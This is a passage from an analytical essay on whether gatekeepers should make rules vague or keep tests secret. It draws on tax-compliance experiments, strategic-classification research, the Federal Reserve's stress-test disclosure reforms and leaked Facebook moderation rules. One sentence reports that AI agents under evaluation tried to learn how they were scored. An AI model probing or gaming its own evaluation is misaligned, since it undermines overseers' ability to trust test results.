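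The earlier calculation shows one way that could happen. Suppose the IRS audits six in ten taxpayers and only those audited face the penalty of 10, so the expected penalty for falling short is 6. If the line is known to be at 5, people comply. If the line is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, the cheapest way of being careful costs about 6.9 including the remaining risk. That is more than the expected penalty for doing nothing, so people stop trying, even though the same mild vagueness made them cautious in the table. Real audit rates are far lower than six in ten, but many people pay what they owe without expecting an audit, and employers report wages whether or not workers want them to.

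Raskolnikov had separately used simulations to study the question. According to Baker and Raskolnikov's summary of that work, greater certainty led taxpayers to take legal positions more likely to survive a challenge, and tended to leave them better off. Under the simulations' assumptions, a tax authority that clarified the law would therefore get more careful returns.

Companies appear to want clear tax law. While governments were rewriting the rules on shifting profits between countries, the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for more clarity about acceptable tax planning, and three-quarters said yes. Baker and Raskolnikov treat the answers as support for their model, since firms that expect targeted enforcement should be willing to pay for clarity even if they don't mind risk. But saying yes didn't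 commit the companies to paying anything. An aggressive planner would also pay a little to know exactly where the legal limit is, and the survey doesn't show how many of the companies that said yes were aggressive planners.

### What people do in experiments

Experiments can hold the stakes constant while changing only the uncertainty. For *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (2004), Baker, Harel and Kugler gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 40 shekels, then about $8, in each of 27 rounds. The students could keep the money or take another 30 shekels and risk being "caught" and fined. At the end, a computer picked two rounds at random and paid the students according to what they had done in those rounds.

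In one round, for example, a student who took the extra money faced a 10% chance of a 60-shekel fine. In a matching round, the chance was either 5% or 15% and the fine was either 50 or 70 shekels, with a coin toss to decide each. In a third version, students saw the same pairs of numbers but did not know which was more likely. The average penalty stayed the same, and taking the money always paid more on average.

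The students took the money in 75 of 132 choices when they knew both the chance and the fine, but in only 31 of 132 when both were uncertain and the odds were unknown. Most of the drop came from introducing any uncertainty. Moving from coin-toss odds to unknown odds had a smaller effect, at the edge of statistical significance. One of the three researchers had predicted in earlier work that people would prefer uncertain penalties to certain ones.

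Standard theory has particular difficulty explaining the result for detection. An even chance that the probability of detection is 5% or 15% amounts to a 10% chance of detection, so nobody who calculates correctly should care about the difference, but the students did. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could use this effect by publicizing short, intensive campaigns of random checks instead of checking at a steady rate. Large companies may calculate more like Baker and Raskolnikov's feedlot than like these students, in which case doubt about detection could deter individuals but have little effect on companies.

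The experiment is limited evidence for vague rules because the students always knew which choice was forbidden. They were unsure only about the odds of getting caught and the size of the fine. In 2009, the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman reported experiments in which people responded differently to doubt about what a law means than to doubt about whether anyone will enforce it, so a result about fines may not carry over to a vague word like "malicious". The stakes in the student experiment were also small, and its researchers called the work preliminary.

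*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested this more closely by varying how unpredictable the legal threshold itself was. Its results resemble the table at the start of this section. When the threshold varied a little, people held back more than an efficient standard would require. As it varied more, they held back less, until they were doing too much of the risky activity. Choices that met the standard became steadily rarer as the variation grew. Even the smallest variation made individuals' choices erratic, so the standard no longer coordinated their behavior.

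Hoeppner and Lyhs's participants didn't have to interpret any wording, however. Baker and Raskolnikov point out that participants moved a slider and saw the payoffs for each position in numbers and on a graph. The moving threshold could stand for doubt about the law, the facts or detection. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to uncertain odds, but it leaves out much of what happens when someone has to decide whether a plan is "reasonable".

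Neither experiment takes much account of people who obey a rule because it is a rule. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, examined such people in two studies with a total of 3,226 American participants. In the first, each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finish line. They started with £1 and lost five pence every second. They were told to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds, but also that nobody would punish them if they didn't.

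When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of people waited for green. When it turned yellow after nine seconds, only 39% did. The proportion who ignored the red light didn't change, so the yellow light led people who would otherwise have waited to move on yellow, which saved them 15 pence.

Bad examples had a similar effect. Some participants first saw another player go after nine seconds, while the light was still red, and 39% of them waited. Adding the yellow light to that example did not reduce compliance further, which suggests that many people needed only one excuse. In the second study, participants disapproved less of going early when the light was yellow. The rule still required everyone to wait for green, but the yellow light gave people room for the kind of self-serving reading that Korobkin worried about.

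With no penalty, the calculation at the start of this section gives no reason to take care, yet more than half of these people waited. A gatekeeper that detects few violations depends heavily on people like them. If it makes its policy vaguer to worry the cheats, it may lose some of this voluntary compliance, particularly once people see others getting away with violations. But the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if a yellow light had also carried some risk of a fine.

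Outside the laboratory, the effect of vagueness is hard to separate from everything else that affects compliance. In *Does Vagueness in Regulation Make an Organization Less Likely to Comply?*, Ganglmair describes a study of German companies' privacy policies from 2014 to 2021. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, requires companies to explain readably what they do with personal data, but it doesn't define readability precisely. After 2018 the companies disclosed much more, but their policies generally became no easier to read.

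Ganglmair argues that the missing definition makes companies less likely to comply. This is plausible because a company can hardly fail a test that nobody has specified. But adding information also tends to make a document harder to read, and a company may not want its customers to understand its policy too well. To draw a firmer conclusion, we would need to compare these companies with similar ones under a numerical readability test, though those companies might write short sentences that still explained nothing.

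### When people silence themselves

The clearest accounts of vague rules suppressing permitted conduct concern censorship. In a 2002 essay, *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, compared the Chinese state to a snake coiled in a light fitting. It hardly moves, but everyone underneath adjusts what they do. Link argued that vague prohibitions serve the censors better than clear ones, because people who don't know what they did wrong will give up a wider range of activities.

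The political scientists Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid studied Chinese journalists and lawyers in *Amplifying Silence* (2012). They estimated that punishments such as imprisonment and violence affected far fewer than 1% of them, and argued that uncertainty about the limits deterred the rest by magnifying the effect of each crackdown. This makes sense when a penalty is ruinous, because even a small chance of crossing the line is worth a large sacrifice to avoid, so people stay far from it however vague it is. A developer whose whole business runs on one AI model has much less to fear than a Chinese dissident, but termination could still cost it more than any single feature is worth.

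We can't tell from these accounts how much speech the vagueness suppressed, because nobody can observe the same journalists under a clear list of banned subjects. The accounts also describe a state that wants people to avoid more than it formally forbids. A gatekeeper that wants defenders to build useful security tools is worse off if they avoid permitted work in the same way.

Stern and Hassid also found that people in this position make up their own rules. Journalists and lawyers shared cautionary stories about colleagues who got into trouble, and drew from them imagined rules for avoiding the same fate. The researchers called these stories "control parables". Developers can do this too. If an AI company suspends the maker of a scanner without giving a reason, other developers may decide that the company forbids scanners, when the actual problem was that this one had been used to attack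 a hospital.

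## Does keeping the test secret stop people gaming it?

Sometimes the rule is clear and the gatekeeper hides only the test it uses to apply it, as the IRS does with its audit formula. The argument for secrecy is that people who can't see the test have little choice but to obey the rule. Computer scientists have studied when this works. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has argued about it in public for a decade. It kept part of its test for large banks secret for years and then gave up the secrecy.

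### A model of gaming

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, sets out the standard model. A bank commits to a classifier that approves or refuses loans. Applicants see the classifier and can then, with some effort or expense, change the facts about themselves that it uses. For example, an applicant might open another credit card, which improves her score without making her any more likely to repay. The bank's error is the share of people it misjudges after they make their changes. A classifier that did well on last year's applications may therefore do badly once people know how it works.

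Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only those with 5 or more will repay. Raising an apparent score by one point takes one unit of effort, and approval is worth two units more than refusal, so people will raise their scores by up to two points if that gets them a loan. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 5, applicants with true scores between 3 and 5 raise their apparent scores to 5, and the bank lends to this 20% of applicants even though they won't repay. If it publishes a cut-off of 7, applicants between 5 and 7 raise their apparent scores to 7 and get loans, but nobody below 5 finds the effort worthwhile, so the bank lends to everyone who will repay and nobody else.

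So a public test can still work despite gaming if the gatekeeper allows for it. But this makes good applicants worse off, since those from 5 to 7 now spend an average of one unit each on looking better than they are.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the bank allows for gaming in this way and then hides the classifier anyway. Applicants can't see the true classifier, f, so they form an estimate of it, f̂ (pronounced "f-hat"), from what they know of other people's applications. They then change their features to suit the estimate. The price of opacity is the difference this makes to the bank's error:

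price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

In each term, the first symbol is the classifier the bank uses and the second is the one applicants respond to. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its test.

Suppose the secret cut-off is 7 and all the applicants think it is 6.8. The two cut-offs give different results only for people between 6.8 and 7, who make up 2% of applicants. But everyone from 4.8 to 6.8 climbs to exactly 6.8, and people between 6.8 and 7 stay put because they think they have already passed. The bank refuses them all, so every good applicant from 5 to 7 loses a loan that she would have got under a public cut-off. The error rises from zero to 20%, which makes the price of opacity 20 percentage points.

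Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose outcome changes. In this example it is ten times the size of the original disagreement, because people who game the test cluster exactly where they believe the line is. Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone thinks the cut-off is 7.2, only the people between 5 and 5.2 give up, and the loss is 2%. Real applicants would make different guesses, and a careful one would aim a little above her best guess, so 20% is an extreme figure.

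To see how much secrecy might reduce accuracy with realistic data, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Their classifier used six features, such as available credit and the length of a person's credit history, to predict whether Prosper had given the request one of its better risk grades. An ordinary classifier got 84% right when nobody gamed it. The strategic classifier did about as well when simulated applicants knew how it worked and gamed it. When each applicant had to estimate how it worked from a few other people's results, its accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. It still fell by about 4 points when applicants had seen 4,096 results.

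With only a few results to learn from, about half of the good applicants who would have passed a public test failed the secret one. The burden also depended on whom people knew. Prosper had records of its users' friendships, so the researchers let each simulated applicant learn from friends and friends of friends. One woman would have got her loan if she had left her application alone, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she changed it and lost the loan. A secret review process at an AI company would similarly favor developers who know other applicants.

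The researchers in this experiment assumed how borrowers would behave instead of observing real ones, and they treated Prosper's grade as the truth without checking who repaid. The 9 and 4 points are therefore poor estimates of how much secrecy would hurt an actual lender, but they give reason to doubt that nearly correct guesses are harmless.

### When secrecy wins

Ghalme and colleagues proved that everyone in the enlargement set would pass if the test were public and fails when it is secret. In their model, then, secrecy can turn approvals into refusals, but it never lets in a cheat whom the public test would have stopped. Whether this helps depends on who is refused, so the price of opacity equals the share of applicants whom secrecy wrongly shuts out minus the share whom it rightly shuts out.

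The cut-off of 7 already kept out the bad applicants, so secrecy could only hurt good ones. Suppose instead that the bank sets a cut-off of 5 without accounting for gaming. If applicants guess that the cut-off is 4.8, the would-be cheats raise their scores to 4.8 and fail, and the bank makes no mistakes. A public cut-off of 5 would have wrongly admitted 20% of applicants, so the price of opacity is −20%. Secrecy helps a gatekeeper most when the test would be easy to game if it were public.

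Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price in a simulation where scores came from two overlapping bell curves, and it stayed negative even as applicants' estimates improved. But they proved that the price must be positive if the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the public test's error. Suppose a public test misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5% can be bad applicants whom secrecy rightly stops, so at least 7% are good applicants whom it wrongly stops. The price is therefore at least 7% minus 5%, or 2%.

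This measure counts all mistakes equally, which may suit a lender but not a company whose models can help people hack into hospitals. Suppose secrecy shuts out some applicants who would get in if the test were published, and that good developers in this group make up 11% of all applicants and attackers 1%. Publishing the test would then lower the error rate by 10 percentage points. Yet if letting in one attacker does more than eleven times as much harm as refusing one good developer, the company should keep the test secret, unless it can tell good developers more about the test than it tells attackers.

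Secrecy can prevent gaming only if the test stays secret. Hardt and colleagues, quoted by Ghalme and colleagues, wrote that secrecy is "not a robust solution" because information may leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Moderation rules, for example, have leaked. In Germany, campaigners asked the public to donate data so that they could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had also tried to learn how they were scored.

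### When the test keeps changing

A gatekeeper might hope to prevent gaming by changing the test before people work it out. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a gatekeeper that judges people one at a time and can revise its classifier as it goes. People can't see the current classifier but know the earlier ones, much as students know last year's cut-off scores for a university. They respond to a weighted average of these earlier classifiers, in which each counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, with γ between 0 and 1.

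In this model, hiding the current classifier multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1−γ) or by k, depending on the circumstances. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10, and the gatekeeper must use a new classifier on seven people before it makes up more than half of the average. Until then, applicants may still be adapting to a test the gatekeeper has dropped.

The number k is the largest number of starting points from which people can end up looking the same. If a student, a professional tester and a criminal can all produce the same application, k is at least 3, and the gatekeeper can't tell from the application who sent it. Shao and colleagues found that k could multiply the number of mistakes even under a public classifier, if people who had no chance of passing changed their features anyway. Secrecy makes such changes more likely, because people don't know they have no chance.

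The result depends on the strong assumptions that some classifier would judge everyone correctly once they had adapted to it, that the gatekeeper can't choose its classifiers at random, and that an applicant may choose whichever of several equally good changes misleads the gatekeeper most. The model also doesn't cover a gatekeeper that hides its old classifiers along with the current one. Since the result concerns the worst case, it doesn't show that secrecy usually multiplies mistakes by anything like ten, but it does undermine the idea that frequent secret changes are a safe default.

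### Telling people part of the test

A gatekeeper can also tell people part of the truth. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Lee Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants share the same beliefs about which classifiers the gatekeeper might be using and how likely each is. The gatekeeper can truthfully rule some of them out. Cohen and colleagues show that doing so can make the gatekeeper's decisions more accurate, even though it also makes people better at gaming.

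To see how, suppose a regulator has fixed the bank's cut-off at 6, and applicants think that 3, 6 and 9 are equally likely.

| What the bank reveals | Who climbs to 6 | Bank's error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | People from 5.33 to 6 | 3.3% |
| The cut-off is not 3 | People from 5 to 6 | 0% |
| The cut-off is 6 | People from 4 to 6 | 10% |

If the bank reveals nothing, climbing to 6 adds a one-in-three chance of approval, which is worth two-thirds of a unit of effort to an applicant. Good applicants between 5 and 5.33 therefore don't climb. If the bank rules out 3, climbing adds a one-in-two chance and is worth a whole unit, so only the good applicants climb, and all of them do. If the bank reveals the exact cut-off, climbing is worth two units, and bad applicants between 4 and 5 get in as well.

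The bank could also have avoided mistakes by publishing a cut-off of 7, had the regulator allowed it. But applicants as a group would then have spent twice as much effort as when the bank rules out only 3, even counting those between 8 and 9 who climb to 9 unnecessarily in that case. So partial disclosure can spare honest people some effort, at least in this example. But it requires the bank to know what applicants believe, and it fails if people can apply repeatedly until they find the cut-off. Cohen and colleagues showed that even working out an applicant's best response is computationally intractable in general, so a real gatekeeper would have trouble predicting the effect of a hint.

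### Useful investments that banks avoid

In the models so far, nothing that people do to pass has any value in itself. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams instead consider a regulator testing banks that are choosing what to invest in. The banks game the regulator's model if it is revealed, but if it is kept secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing.

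Suppose a bank could lend to a new kind of business. It would gain $10 million if the loan passed the regulator's test and lose $30 million if it failed. If the bank estimates a 30% chance of failure, it would lose $2 million on average by lending, so it doesn't lend, even if the loan would have passed. The secret test therefore causes over-compliance. The four-person firm in the earlier example faces the same calculation when it doesn't know how an AI company will review a new feature.

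Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can solve the problem of lost investment by making the test easier, but that disclosing some information may still be better, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does relatively little damage. Their analysis doesn't support either full secrecy or full disclosure as a general rule. A regulator would need to know how much useful lending its secrecy prevents, which is hard to observe.

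### The Federal Reserve's secret models

Stress tests began in the United States in 2009, during the financial crisis. The Fed imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to project how much each large bank would lose. Since 2020 the results have helped set how much capital each bank must hold. Fed staff explain the formula in a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A bank's "stress capital buffer" is the fall in its capital ratio during the imagined recession plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% and dividends are 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5%.

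Everyone knew that a bank had to be able to survive a severe recession and keep lending. The Fed also published the recession scenario and each bank's results. It described its models in general terms but kept the full details secret.

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this secrecy in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2016). He argued that banks with the full computer code could arrange their portfolios to suit the model and take risks in the areas it measured badly. This can happen even if the model is right on average. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in each of two kinds of loan and would lose 5% of both in a recession. The Fed's model projects losses of 3% on one and 7% on the other, so its errors cancel out and it correctly projects a total loss of $1 billion. If the bank sees the model and moves all $20 billion into the loans with the 3% projection, the projected loss drops to $600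 million, but the true loss is still $1 billion.

Tarullo also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks copied the Fed's model instead of building their own and all had the same blind spots. He contrasted the stress test with a pollution limit, where a factory that adjusts its emissions to fit the regulator's model has done what the regulator wanted. A bank that adjusts its portfolio to fit the Fed's model may only have found the model's errors.

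An AI company can use the same contrast to decide which parts of its own test to publish. Publishing a part does little harm if developers can pass it only by making their tools safer, but is riskier if they can pass just by describing those tools differently.

Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in the models, as Tarullo acknowledged. The Fed relied instead on a group of its own experts who hadn't designed them. Tarullo said the Fed was considering publishing its projected losses for typical portfolios, and the Federal Reserve (2019) later agreed to release significantly more information about the models. Banks could presumably learn more from their own results, which showed each year what the Fed expected them to lose on different types of loan. A large bank with a decade of results and a staff of modelers was probably much better informed than a Prosper borrower with a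 few friends.

### The banks' challenge

The banks still objected to capital requirements that they couldn't check. In testimony to Congress, Covas (2024) argued that the Fed was violating the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires federal agencies to let the public comment on proposed rules. The Fed changed its tests every year without inviting comment. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, maintained that opening the models to comment would have few drawbacks and that fears of gaming were "misplaced or significantly overstated". Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, the same month it announced that it would revise the tests.

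The Fed published its proposals in October 2025. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in a Federal Reserve press release (2025) that the Board had committed to more transparency "in an effort to avoid litigation". She also supported the change on principle, and the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that she was disappointed it had taken a lawsuit to get the Board to act. She complained that the results swung unreasonably from year to year and that there was no meaningful way to appeal.

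Under the proposals, the Fed would publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its models. Every year it would invite comments on the recession scenario and on any material change to the models. Aiken and colleagues proposed to count a change as material if it could alter any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1. The staff expected the public to find ways to improve the models, banks to plan better, and investors to be able to judge banks' risks more accurately.

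They proposed to start the test from banks' positions on September 30 instead of December 31, to leave time for comments. The draft scenario would come out after that date, around October 15, so banks would also find it harder to rearrange their main balance sheets to suit that year's scenario. But banks would still know the models and could plan around those for years.

The staff conceded that disclosure could encourage a monoculture, or delay important changes while risks built up where the test was lenient. Governor Christopher Waller nevertheless supported the proposals because he expected them to build confidence in the fairness of the process and improve the models (Waller, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025).

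### Barr's objections

Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the proposals, predicted the kind of gaming that Tarullo had described. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he said banks would buy assets whose risks the Fed underestimated. They might also make their balance sheets look safer for the test, or buy temporary hedges that they couldn't realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks bought the same favorably treated assets, they could create a new risk to the whole financial system.

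Barr also objected to how the models would change after publication. Banks have reason to complain only when a model overestimates their losses, so answering their comments could gradually weaken the test. An annual round of comments might also make the test too slow to catch new risks. These objections would apply even if no bank rearranged its portfolio to game the test.

The Fed expected the package to leave total capital requirements roughly unchanged. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion, which would mean lower requirements. The Fed expected changes to its model of banks' revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have reason to inflate. He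 also complained that the Fed acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate how much this would reduce capital.

He had already suggested another solution, which was to separate capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). In the strategic classification model, people game a test only as far as passing is worth the effort, so they would game it less if less were at stake. But a supervisor would then have to set capital requirements in some other way, and banks could try to game that instead.

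### The final rules

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Fed adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, by 6 votes to 1. Barr again dissented. The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed must seek comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. It will also base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's latest two results. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it includes only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the annual swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

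Some of the details may limit gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market shocks a year, and only the one that causes the greater loss will count, so a hedge against just one of them will help less. Averaging two years' results also halves the immediate benefit of a trick that works for only one year, although it does the same to the immediate penalty for a bank that has become riskier.

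Industry groups welcomed the rules and said that transparency and public participation would make the tests more accurate. Barr warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, argued that the tests were increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements. He wanted the Fed to use them more flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

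We can't yet tell who is right about gaming. The Federal Reserve (2026) planned to use largely the same models in 2026 as in 2025, and it kept banks' existing buffers in place while it worked on reforms. Barr (2026) took the buffer freeze as a sign that the tests were already stagnating, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that large banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any year since 2020. That could reflect stronger banks or a milder test, and Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as relatively mild. Banks also had less to gain from gaming that year's results because their buffers were frozen.

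Better evidence could come from the banks' own loss estimates. If their portfolios shift toward loans on which the Fed projects smaller losses than the banks do, Barr's fear will look justified. If banks expand useful lending that the old test had made too uncertain, disclosure will have brought the kind of benefit that Leitner and Williams describe. Both could happen at once, and it may take a real recession to show whether the disclosed models underestimated losses. If they did, the Fed would have to build different models, because the banks would still know the published ones.

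## What followed when moderation rules were leaked or published?

Like the Fed, social media companies had to choose how much to disclose, but journalists often made that choice for them. For years the companies published short, general standards for users and kept long, exact rules for the people who reviewed posts. From 2012, reporters repeatedly obtained the exact rules, and in 2018 Facebook published its own. Facebook then had about two billion users, many of whom must have had a reason to post content that came as close as possible to breaking the rules.

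### Short standards, long rules

In 2008 Facebook's reviewers worked from a single page of things to delete, such as nudity and Hitler. Dave Willner, who joined the content team around then, told ProPublica that the page ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Willner found that people couldn't apply broad words consistently. Forty college students asked to delete all racist speech, he said, would disagree about what was racist. In 2009 he wrote most of a rulebook of about 15,000 words, which based decisions on things reviewers could see. In his example, a reviewer can't reliably delete photos of ugly clothes but can delete photos of orange hats.

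The economics of rules and standards would predict this change. Facebook had a huge number of similar cases, its users no longer came mostly from American colleges, and from 2010 it hired reviewers in Hyderabad who didn't share the Californian staff's assumptions. YouTube made a similar change. In 2006, sixty people reviewed its flagged videos, and one team worked from a page of bullet points. By 2011, users were uploading more than twice as much video as two years earlier, and a long list of rules and exceptions had largely replaced the bullet points.

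While training reviewers in India, Facebook saw that vague wording could lead them to remove too much. It gave one group a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, the group was removing pictures of people kissing with open mouths, according to Jud Hoffman, who ran global policy.

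Hoffman's team also wrote a test for threats of violence. Reviewers checked a post for four details (time, place, method and target) and removed it if it gave any three. They would remove a threat to stab a named woman at a party, because it gives the method, the target and the place. A platform has good reason to keep a test like this secret, because someone who knows it can leave out a detail and still frighten the target.

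But hiding a rule didn't always prevent gaming. Reviewers who received a complaint of bullying usually couldn't tell whether the two people had a history or which of them had more power. So Facebook decided to remove a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that people used this to get rid of posts that weren't bullying. They didn't need the rulebook to do this, because they could see that complaints worked.

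### The first leaks

In 2012 a worker at oDesk, a contractor that reviewed posts for Facebook, gave the website Gawker a copy of oDesk's manual, which was its own version of Facebook's rules rather than Facebook's text. It still showed how fine the distinctions had become. Reviewers could leave up pictures of crushed heads as long as no insides were showing. They could leave up an empty threat against Paul McCartney but had to remove one against President Obama.

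A much larger leak followed in May 2017, when the Guardian published the "Facebook Files". International Business Times' *Facebook leak* reported that the collection contained more than 100 manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts on subjects including violence, revenge porn, self-harm and animal abuse. Morris (2017) explained in *Facebook’s Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* that reviewers generally left up videos of violent deaths and marked them as disturbing, because Facebook thought such images mattered for public awareness.

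Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy, defended both the rules and their secrecy. According to Fortune (2017), she said Facebook did not publish all of its methods, to discourage people from finding "workarounds". This is the standard argument for secrecy, but she did not estimate how common workarounds were or how much more common they would become if Facebook published everything.

A month later ProPublica published Facebook's training slides on hate speech. Facebook removed attacks on a group only if every trait that defined the group was on its list of protected traits, which included race, sex and religion.

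| Group attacked | Protected trait | Unprotected trait | Attack removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race and sex | None | Yes |
| Female drivers | Sex | Driving | No |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religion | Being radicalized | No |
| Black children | Race | Age | No, until Facebook protected age |

The results could be hard to defend. Clay Higgins, a U.S. congressman, called for people to hunt and kill "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up. Didi Delgado, a Boston poet, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for a week. According to the slides, Facebook allowed users to call migrants "filthy" but not "filth".

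Anyone who read the slides could see that adding one word might turn a forbidden attack into a permitted one. But there is no sign that Higgins had read them, and his wording seems to have passed by luck. Hiding a rule that forbids too little makes it harder to exploit on purpose, but some harmful posts will still get through by accident, and nobody outside the company can point out the mistake.

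According to ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules Allows Vile Posts to Stay*, Facebook responded to the report by adding age to its protected traits, so its reviewers could remove attacks on black children. It kept the rule about subgroups, so users could still attack poor children or Indian taxi drivers.

### How well the rules predicted decisions

For the same follow-up report, ProPublica asked Facebook to explain its handling of 49 posts that readers thought it had got wrong. Facebook admitted 22 mistakes and defended 19 decisions. Six other posts broke the rules, but reviewers had never judged them. For the last two, Facebook said it had too little information to answer. Since readers picked posts whose outcome they disagreed with, 22 out of 49 isn't an estimate of how often reviewers erred in general.

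Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in a November 2018 note that review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released the note among its correspondence. Facebook was reviewing over two million items a day, so a 10% error rate across all content would have meant at least 200,000 mistakes daily. Zuckerberg blamed the vast majority of mistakes on the difficulty of applying the policies, not on disagreement about what they should be.

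So a user who knew the exact rule and followed it still couldn't count on her post staying up. Zuckerberg didn't say whether the error rate was the same for permitted and forbidden posts. If it was, her post had a little under a 90% chance of staying up once a reviewer looked at it. Facebook could have come close to calibrated guidance by publishing an error rate for each rule, with mistaken removals counted separately from mistaken approvals.

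In 2017, Facebook usually didn't tell users which rule they had broken, and only people who had lost a whole profile, page or group could appeal. Leslie Mac, whose account Facebook restored after a news site wrote about her, concluded that it took publicity to get mistakes fixed. Repeated complaints sometimes worked too. Members of a feminist group called Double Standards reported the same posts together, hoping to reach a sympathetic reviewer, although Facebook said it recognized duplicate reports and limited how often it reviewed each post.

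### Facebook publishes its rules

On April 24, 2018, Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018) wrote that this would help people understand where Facebook drew the line on difficult subjects and let outside experts suggest improvements. She didn't mention the possibility of users working around the rules. Cheddar reported that Facebook had previously hidden the guidelines to stop users gaming the system, and that it changed its approach to regain trust after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data.

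The newly published guidelines were much more exact. The earlier public standard on violence had told users that Facebook removed content that "glorifies violence", while the guidelines listed 18 types of image that reviewers removed, including visible internal organs and burning people. Facebook also began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. A person would review each appeal, typically within 24 hours. Fortune (2018) expected many people to welcome the greater visibility even if they disagreed with the limits Facebook had set.

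If Bickert's earlier concern was right, more posts should have fallen just within the rules after Facebook published them in April 2018. No published study appears to have measured this. Facebook could have checked by comparing random samples of posts from before and after publication and counting how many fell just within each rule. For example, a rise in posts with exactly two of the four details of a threat would have been strong evidence that users were gaming the rules.

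Even Facebook would have had trouble interpreting the figures, because it changed so much else that year. It was doubling its safety and security staff to 20,000, and software was finding far more hate speech before anyone reported it. The Guardian and ProPublica had also published some of the rules a year earlier, so the most determined users may already have adapted. Comparing the rules that had leaked with those that hadn't would have helped with this last problem.

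Facebook disclosed more after publishing its rules, which is weak evidence that publication was not a disaster. From November 2018 it published minutes of the meetings at which staff discussed changes to the rules. Facebook's *Content Standards Forum* (2018) describes these as fortnightly meetings where specialists presented either an early notice of an issue or a recommendation. The company also promised a log of every change to the public standards. It might have stopped if gaming of the rules had become severe, but it may have tolerated a fair amount of gaming to avoid the embarrassment of going back to secret rules.

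### What the published rules left out

Bickert had written in April that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal guidelines. In December 2018 the New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of rulebooks that reviewers were also using. According to the Benton Institute's *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, an employee had leaked them because he feared Facebook had too much power and too little oversight, and made too many mistakes.

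Many of these pages applied the general rules to particular countries. According to one slide for moderators, any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar, pointed out that Indian law forbids blasphemy only in certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence (Berkman Klein Center, *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, 2018). Indian users could not have found this mistake in the published standards, even though it was causing their posts to be removed.

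Other instructions changed too quickly for a public rulebook. Facebook normally forbade praise of the Taliban, but in June 2018 moderators were told by email to allow it if the user mentioned the group's decision to enter a ceasefire, according to The Times of Israel's *How Facebook monitors harmful content*. Publishing this sensible exception immediately would have helped Afghans who wanted to welcome the truce, but it would also have shown Taliban supporters what to mention to keep their praise from being removed.

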